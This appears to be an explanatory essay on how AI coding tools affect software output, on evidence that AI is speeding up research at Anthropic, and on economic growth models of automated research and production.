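The test shows how failed attempts add to the price of AI labour. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per attempt. If it completed 12 per cent of the tasks, each completed task cost about $430. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9 per cent at $16.29 per attempt, or about $150 per completed task. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

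### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

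*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one organisation from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI tools may not have caused all of that rise. Developers started using them at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after, and then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. The answer depends on what they subtract:

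| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Each developer against their own past, at the April 2026 level of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing month-to-month changes across the company | 1.46 |
| Average effect, compared only with colleagues who had not yet started | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest figures are statistically weak, and the researchers think these figures understate an effect that grows with use.

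Much of the disagreement comes from early 2026, when output rose steeply across the company. If better AI models made everyone more productive at once, removing company-wide changes also removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is above 1.46. If managers were pressing everyone to submit more, the lower figures are more accurate.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes per developer both more than doubled, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

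Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in software projects created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the gain in older projects could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to their age.

Checking the code became the hard part. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by letting AI review the code:

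| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author.

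Quality did not obviously suffer, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. But that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed, and code that works today may be hard to maintain in three years. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that people had written with AI. They approved such contributions from outsiders faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from a project's core members.

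He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and paid for as much of it as developers wanted. They cite earlier controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but also a 2025 study in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. The slowdown is consistent with the weak gains in the company's older code.

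### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is still an intermediate step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed work through to releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

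AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer. Autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request. Together, they raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases rose by 30 per cent.

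These figures make the gap between commits and releases look somewhat larger than it is. The 180 per cent increase in commits includes those made by autonomous agents, but the agents could not publish releases, so they contributed nothing to the 30 per cent increase in releases. Without autonomous agents, the comparison is between about 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. Both totals also combine effects from different groups of developers, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022.

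The gap is still large, and it appears for each kind of tool separately:

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 228% (taken as given) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
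| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model column comes from treating software as a chain of stages. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with their own effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work. They also give the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. If that output is X times its old level and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula for complements gives

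output of the next stage = (0.75 · X^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 for files, putting in 1.54 gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down the column.

In the same chain, an unlimited amount of AI-written code would raise releases by only 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for the extra code that came with autocomplete. On this model, autocomplete had already produced almost all the gain available from extra code alone in 2022. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, so they must have done more than write extra code. Demirer and colleagues think these agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, and that the gap may narrow as AI takes on more of those stages.

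The model has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only five results, and Demirer and colleagues describe it as highly stylised. The 20 per cent figure also combines products with very different results. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code published about 29 per cent more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents were close to zero. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract programmers who are more skilled.

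### More apps, but no more use

New apps are easier to count than most kinds of output, and their number has risen. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by 2026. A long decline in new apps on Google's Play Store ended.

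Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

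Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not made users much better off. That seems right for apps meant for a wide public, but the study's measure of benefit would miss a program someone writes for a family or a small office. Five people might find it very useful and never rate it. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI saves the most work.

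### Why output rises less than activity

The most convincing explanation is that people still do much of the work after the code is written. The gains shrink from stage to stage, and reviewers at the company that set the target had about twice as much to review as before. These data come from software, where tests catch many errors automatically. In fields without such tests, checking might limit output sooner.

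Some of the extra activity is just longer code, because AI agents tend to use more lines for the same job. This could explain part of the 741 per cent rise in lines, but not the gap between commits and releases. Autocomplete shows the same pattern, even though developers accept or reject each of its suggestions. The average commit did not get smaller after developers adopted AI, so they were not simply splitting the same work into more commits.

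Some of the gap between code and releases probably arises because it takes time to turn code into a product. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, and the estimates cover only the first 30 weeks, so they would miss software that takes a year to finish. Counting releases may also understate output if each new version contains more than versions used to.

Two explanations fit the data on the flat use of new apps equally well. Many of the new apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish something that nobody has tested properly. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users may have no extra time to discover and try them. In the second case, better AI programmers would not help much.

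Whether the gap closes depends partly on why the gains have grown over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers submitted more pull requests the longer they had used AI. They may have been getting better at using it, but the models also improved over those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that for people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out, the gain stayed fairly steady while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5. The gain from autocomplete did not grow during months when its model stayed the same. These results suggest that better models matter more than practice, at least for early adopters.

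### AI labour in AI research

AI research is a good place to look for larger gains, since much of it is programming and the people doing it have the best models. Clark argues that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the training of a small language model. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026.

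The results are weaker when the goal is a better model rather than faster code. In PostTrainBench, AI agents train small language models further to improve their scores on a set of tests. In spring 2026, the models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions that the models' developers produced.

Clark thinks that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but that most progress in AI comes from patient engineering, which doesn't need them. He cites a test in which researchers had a Gemini model attempt about 700 open mathematical problems. It produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered somewhat interesting. Models have improved since then, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by autumn 2026 AI had helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years.

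In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two whole research projects, on questions that human researchers had already worked on. The agents did the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but the outcome fits METR's finding that models can do the technical work of research and still fail to produce an evaluation that METR's staff would use.

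AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported that month in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

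These figures measure how companies divide up work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its work to AI without making progress any faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to argue that agents at OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter pieces of real work than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published equally detailed figures.

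### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached it. In September, it still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. It also let METR investigate.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judges that, overall, progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal test results, computing power and staff numbers, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's best score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025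 as it did before.

The estimate changes a good deal with the models and methods included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") report several versions, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an earlier one from Anthropic:

| Estimate | Speed of progress, compared with before |
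| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Part of the apparent acceleration could be a return to normal, because METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so the gain could be smaller on work that depends on judgement.

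METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers.

If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times its original speed, just short of a doubling. On these central estimates, METR's finding is nearly compatible with Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled its pace. But the range of 1.3 to 3 is far wider than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so the evidence is too imprecise to show whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace.

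In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Those who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the company faster by the same amount.

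The polls and the test scores could both be roughly right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work about twice as fast overall. The unchanged work would include waiting for experiments to run and deciding what to try next. Employees might also be reporting how much more they do, including experiments that would not have been worth a person's time. The gap between work done and overall progress would then be like the gap between commits and releases.

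Most of the gain currently comes from people who use AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. It saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop capabilities advancing over the following 12 months. METR says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

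## Which of the differences would make growth accelerate?

METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but the faster pace could continue, fade or keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. They point out that fully automating AI research does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI systems doing the research improve.

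The idea production function shows what each difference between AI workers and people would do if we add them one at a time.

### A fixed number of AI workers

Suppose AI workers take over all research and their number never changes. In the formula g = L^λ / A^β, the top of the fraction then stays constant while the bottom rises, so growth slows as technology improves. If growth starts at g₁, then after t years it is

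g = g₁ ÷ (1 + β · g₁ · t)

In an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, replacing the researchers with 100 times as many AI workers raises growth to 20 per cent. Growth then falls to 6.7 per cent after ten years, returns to 2 per cent after 45 years, and keeps falling.

Making the workers 100 times faster would produce a bigger burst of growth, because faster workers don't get in each other's way. But however high growth starts, it can't exceed 1/(βt) after t years. With β = 1, the limit is 2 per cent after 50 years and 1 per cent after 100, even if the researchers think a million times as fast as people.

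The owner can start this burst within days by copying the best available worker onto every chip, but copying can't prolong the burst without more chips.

### More chips every year

The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. If the research workforce grew that fast, the continuous rate of long-run technological growth (λn/β) would be about 30 times as high as with a workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, technology would advance by about 47 per cent a year instead of 1.3 per cent.

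With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the continuous growth rate would rise from 2 per cent to 30 per cent in about six years, and then level off near 60 per cent. That final rate is extremely fast but steady, though the rise towards it could look like a self-sustaining acceleration. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, technology would eventually grow more slowly too.

Copying helps growth accelerate because each new chip can immediately run a fully trained worker. Sharing one training run across copies could also double long-run growth, until extra training stopped helping.

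### Better software adds workers

So far, research has improved technology without changing the number of researchers. But if the technology is AI software, an improvement lets the same chips run more AI workers. Let A be the efficiency of the software and K the amount of compute. The workforce is then L = A · K, and

g = K^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With K fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Kremer's model has the same feedback loop, except that new ideas enlarge the population by increasing the food supply rather than by making code more efficient.

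The feedback loop depends on copying AI workers. When better software halves the computation an AI worker needs, the owner can use the freed computation to run a second copy immediately, without waiting for another person to be trained.

The table compares the cases. It shows how long a thousandfold (strictly, 1,024-fold) improvement in technology would take if λ is 0.6 and technology is at first improving at a rate of one doubling a year:

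| Research workforce | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 89 years | 340,000 years |
| Grows 4% a year | 48 years | 380 years |
| Grows 3.3-fold a year, with the supply of chips | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| Grows with better software, on fixed chips | 7.2 years | 7,800 years |
| Grows with both | 2.5 years | 12 years |

With λ/β at 1.2, the software loop takes technology to infinity after about 14 years if the supply of chips is fixed, and after about 3.4 years if it keeps growing, though some limit would stop it first. Even at 1.2, growth in the supply of chips produces the thousandfold improvement sooner than the software loop does on its own. At 0.32, the software loop achieves very little without more chips. Fast progress over the next decade may therefore depend less on whether λ/β is above 1 than on whether companies can keep adding chips.

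### How strong is the software loop?

Trammell and Korinek report a 2025 review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency has improved, which implies a λ/β above 1. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the companies' compute for experiments also grew quickly. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and compute as research effort and get a λ/β of about 1, which is the boundary value.

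The need for experiments could keep the feedback loop from accelerating growth. If AI labour has a weight of 0.7 in research and the number of experiments stays fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.7 × λ/β > 1. A λ/β of 1.2 then gives 0.84, which is too low, while 1.9 gives 1.33. The problem is smaller if better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, because the same chips can then run more experiments.

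AI may also improve some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out using equal resources and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Growth could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

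Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence that better training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stops growing, better algorithms eventually add nothing. This pattern might not be inherent, because researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale while compute was growing so fast. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

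AI systems that do research could have advantages that past data don't reflect. Trammell and Korinek note that spending more on human researchers only adds separate brains, which communicate slowly, whereas spending more on AI can also make the systems larger. That might raise λ. They also cite a model by Agrawal and colleagues in which ideas get harder to find partly because people can't keep large combinations of existing ideas in mind. β might be lower for AI systems that could.

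Even so, research may need information that comes only from using technology. If AI researchers have to learn from its use in factories, hospitals and offices, the supply of useful information will grow with the economy rather than with the number of AI copies. Output growth would then limit how fast the software loop could run.

### Labour as something money can buy

When a factory doubles its machines but keeps the same staff, output usually less than doubles. This is why investment alone can't sustain growth in an ordinary economy. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, until yearly investment only replaces the machines that wear out.

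AI workers could remove this limit, because owners can buy them as they buy machines. In the simplest case, where machines can do everything that people do, output is proportional to the stock of machines. Suppose each machine produces half its own cost in a year, its owner reinvests half of that, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out annually. The stock then grows by 20 per cent a year, even without new inventions. If technology also improves, each machine builds more machines each year, so growth speeds up.

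Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for investment alone to produce growth of more than 30 per cent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. With no technological progress, they find that

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost of enough hardware to match a human brain's computation at about $15,000, which requires s to be at least 20 per cent. Many countries already save that much. They also find that delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce growth only slightly.

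The $15,000 covers chips but not a robot body. If the average AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot, the economy would have to save 83 per cent of its output, by the same formula. If it saved 20 per cent, it would grow by about 7 per cent a year, before subtracting anything for robots that wear out. That is still more than double the usual rate of rich economies, but it shows how much the argument depends on cheap machines for physical work.

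### Automating research or production

Trammell and Korinek show what happens when machines do the research and output pays for more machines. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1 per cent. Output is then proportional to A · K^α, where K is now the stock of machines of all kinds. If that stock grows in line with output, then

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Better technology raises output, the output pays for machines, and those machines produce more output, which pays for still more machines. Putting this K into the idea production function in place of researchers gives

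g ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which means that λ/β must be greater than 1 − α:

| What machines can do | α | λ/β needed for growth to speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All research, but production is limited by human labour | 0 | above 1 |
| All research, and a third of the weight in production | 0.33 | above 0.67 |
| All research and all production, but land and raw materials are limited | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
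| All research and all production, with nothing in fixed supply | 1 | above 0 |

The best-known estimates of λ/β for the whole economy are about one third and three fifths. Both are below the thresholds in the first two rows and well above those in the last two. This explains Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion that automating production would robustly raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

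Erdil and Besiroglu write the same condition as λ/β + α > 1. With λ/β at 0.32, any α above 0.68 meets it, so growth could accelerate even if doubling all the machines fell well short of doubling output.

Automating research alone would still raise growth. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and λ/β is one third, long-run technological growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, because better technology would raise output, which would pay for more AI researchers. Technology could also grow much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, about as many as the world has human researchers now, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The United States spends less than 2 per cent of its output on information-processing equipment, so it could buy many more chips.

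Automating research may not raise growth if faster invention discourages investment in research. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which invention has two stages, and speeding up one discourages investment in the other so much that growth falls.

Automating production alone has a more predictable effect. If technology improves at a fixed rate, output grows at 1/(1 − α) times that rate, where α is capital's share of income. Today α is about a third, so the multiple is 1.5. If production were fully automated and land and raw materials earned 5 per cent of income, α would be 95 per cent and the multiple would be 20. Technological progress of 1 per cent a year would then produce growth of 20 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent.

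### Would natural resources stop it?

Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources would hold back growth soon. Less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. The share of income going to resources should rise before they run short, and it isn't noticeably rising.

The 5 per cent share might not stay constant, though. If machines multiply and resources are hard to replace, resources will take a growing share. Output will then eventually grow only as fast as people or machines find ways to use resources better. If λ is less than β, growth would then slow even if everything were automated. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before this happens.

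### Why Restrepo finds no explosion

In Restrepo's model, AI can eventually do all the work that growth requires, yet growth never becomes explosive. Output grows exactly as fast as compute when AI does only production. When AI also does research,

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The extra term appears because some of the compute improves technology, which makes the rest more productive. If compute grew by 30 per cent a year and 1/β were 0.32, output would grow by about 41 per cent a year. That rate would be extremely high, but it would stay constant.

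Restrepo reaches a different conclusion from Trammell and Korinek because he makes two assumptions that prevent lasting feedback. He assumes that compute grows at a constant rate regardless of output, so higher output doesn't lead to more chips. He also assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, which ends the feedback from better software. If owners could instead spend a fixed share of rising output on more compute, growth in his model would accelerate too.

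The software assumption must be right eventually, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. The chip assumption seems less natural, since companies buy more chips when they earn more. But even steady growth in compute can't last forever. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could eventually rise from about 10^21 to 10^54 operations a second. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that level in 64 years.

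### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that none rules it out. They take regulation most seriously. Governments could restrict the development or use of AI enough to prevent a tenfold rise in growth. But a country that allowed AI workers could gain a lot, and training AI systems keeps getting cheaper, so the restrictions would probably have to be global and last a long time.

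Other objections concern inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land, energy and physical capital. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that those who raise them rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. A shortage that limits growth to 40 per cent a year has very different implications from one that limits it to 4 per cent. The resource calculation above is the kind of estimate they want, and on its numbers the limit on land alone would not rule out growth of 20 per cent.

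Some people doubt that growth would accelerate because they expect consumers to prefer goods and services produced by people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underestimates what AI would be like if it could replace people in most tasks. Parents might insist on a human nursery teacher, but they probably wouldn't care whether a person designed the building's heating. Still, if people spent most of their income on human services, measured output could grow slowly even as machine-made goods became almost free.

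AI might also automate work too gradually to accelerate growth, or be too unreliable for companies to trust. These are reasons to doubt that AI workers will soon replace people, but not evidence that growth would stay slow if they did. Erdil and Besiroglu add that rapid automation could produce a surge in output even without lasting feedback. The surge would be a very large increase in the level of output, rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

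They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also warn that growth models have never been tested under such conditions, and that institutions may matter more to growth than the number of workers. Their argument that labour would become something money can buy seems strong, but growth theory can't establish whether AI will be able to do nearly all work.

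### Several loops at once

A loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone may be strong enough in combination with others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which several research sectors improve each other's productivity. Better software helps researchers design chips, and better chips can run more AI software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

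A simplified example shows how loops combine. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of hardware research, with people doing the rest, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software times the efficiency of chips. Leaving out the economic loop, growth speeds up if

(λ/β for software) + f × (λ/β for hardware) > 1

If λ/β is 0.9 for software, automating software research alone would not make growth keep speeding up, because that requires a total above 1. But λ/β for semiconductors is estimated at about 5, so automating just 5 per cent of hardware research as well would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.15. If λ/β for hardware were only 0.32, the same automation would add less than 0.02, and growth would not keep speeding up.

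Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. With numbers based on trends in AI progress, their model reaches a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The simulation is simple, and it assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved and which may be the hardest step. Six years is an estimate of what would follow full automation, not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. The condition on bottlenecks is also hard to meet, because AI would have to learn even the last few research tasks quickly.

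The more useful result may be that 5 per cent automation outside the software loop could make growth accelerate even if λ/β is slightly below 1. Estimates of the software loop alone could therefore be a poor guide to whether growth will accelerate.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much further progress each extra point on the index produces. The loop has three steps:

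1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some percentage, x.
2. Each 1 per cent of extra research effort raises the efficiency of AI algorithms by λ/β per cent in the long run.
3. Each 1 per cent of extra efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

The loop sustains itself if one extra point leads to at least one more:

x × λ/β × 0.065 > 1

For the second step, they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so λ/β is 1. The condition then requires x to be above about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

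They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

At 9 per cent, each extra point leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to about 0.32 of another, and so on. Including the first, these add up to 2.3 points. The feedback would more than double the effect of adding researchers or chips, but it would not keep progress accelerating unless more were added.

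### How reliable is the 9 per cent?

The fourfold gain comes from engineers' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, while x should measure the whole research effort, including experiments. Both problems suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent.

However, acceleration depends on the gain from the latest point, and 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero over those 16 points, the gain from the last point would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

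The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of this differ a lot. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

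Cunningham and colleagues cite all four rates. At the highest rate, even the 9 per cent average would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's rapidly rising use of coding models suggests. Faster growth in effort would lower λ/β and raise the threshold.

A separate calculation suggests that the threshold is still some way off. From data on how much inference compute a better model saves, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one extra point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers to find the effect on total research effort. For that effect to reach 15 per cent, the share would have to be at least half, and perhaps all, of research spending. AI companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still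 small compared with spending on staff and experiments. This evidence is also weak, because the data are from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks.

The third step assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more training compute. This may be wrong if better algorithms mainly help very large models. The method for estimating λ/β also assumes steady progress, so it would become less accurate just as an acceleration began. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what to measure. AI companies could test how much each new model adds to research and publish how much they spend on running AI workers.

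### Research first, or the whole economy?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the economic value of AI will come from automating work across the economy rather than research. Growth models give this view considerable support. If production is automated, almost any λ/β is enough to make growth accelerate, whereas automating research alone requires a higher λ/β than the economy as a whole seems to have. Broad automation would also bring in revenue to buy chips and provide practical experience that research may need.

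Research may also depend on the wider economy for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite arguments that a lack of good data could hold back AI, including work by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu. For example, a company that wants AI to get better at running a warehouse may first have to use it in one.

Those who expect research to come first reply that software is unusual because people can use a better algorithm without first building a factory. Estimates of λ/β are also much higher for software than for the economy as a whole. Research may also be easier for AI than most other work. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study that ranked 11 groups of occupations by how much language models could affect them, and scientists and researchers came first. Software also suits AI because computers can check much of the work.

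Even if automated research could not produce lasting acceleration by itself, it might bring forward the automation of everything else. AI systems doing research could design better robots, cheaper chips, and AI systems that learn new jobs from fewer examples. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that an otherwise temporary burst of progress could lead to a permanent change. This seems to be the best reply to Erdil and Barnett, because one can agree with them that broad automation matters most for growth and still hold that research is central to achieving it.

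The economy so far shows little sign of broad automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These results are consistent with the research-first view, which holds that AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies before economic statistics showed much. The view is therefore hard to refute with economic data, and evidence from inside AI companies is more informative.

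AI companies already use their earnings to buy chips that help them earn more, and their revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But investors pay for most of their spending. For now, better models help companies buy more chips partly by raising investors' expectations of future profit, and this funding could disappear quickly if investors became less optimistic.

The two sides may also be talking about different capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A self-sustaining acceleration in software needs only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, each improvement in software must continue to make AI better at other work. If software improvements start to help less with other work, software can continue to accelerate without broad capabilities accelerating.

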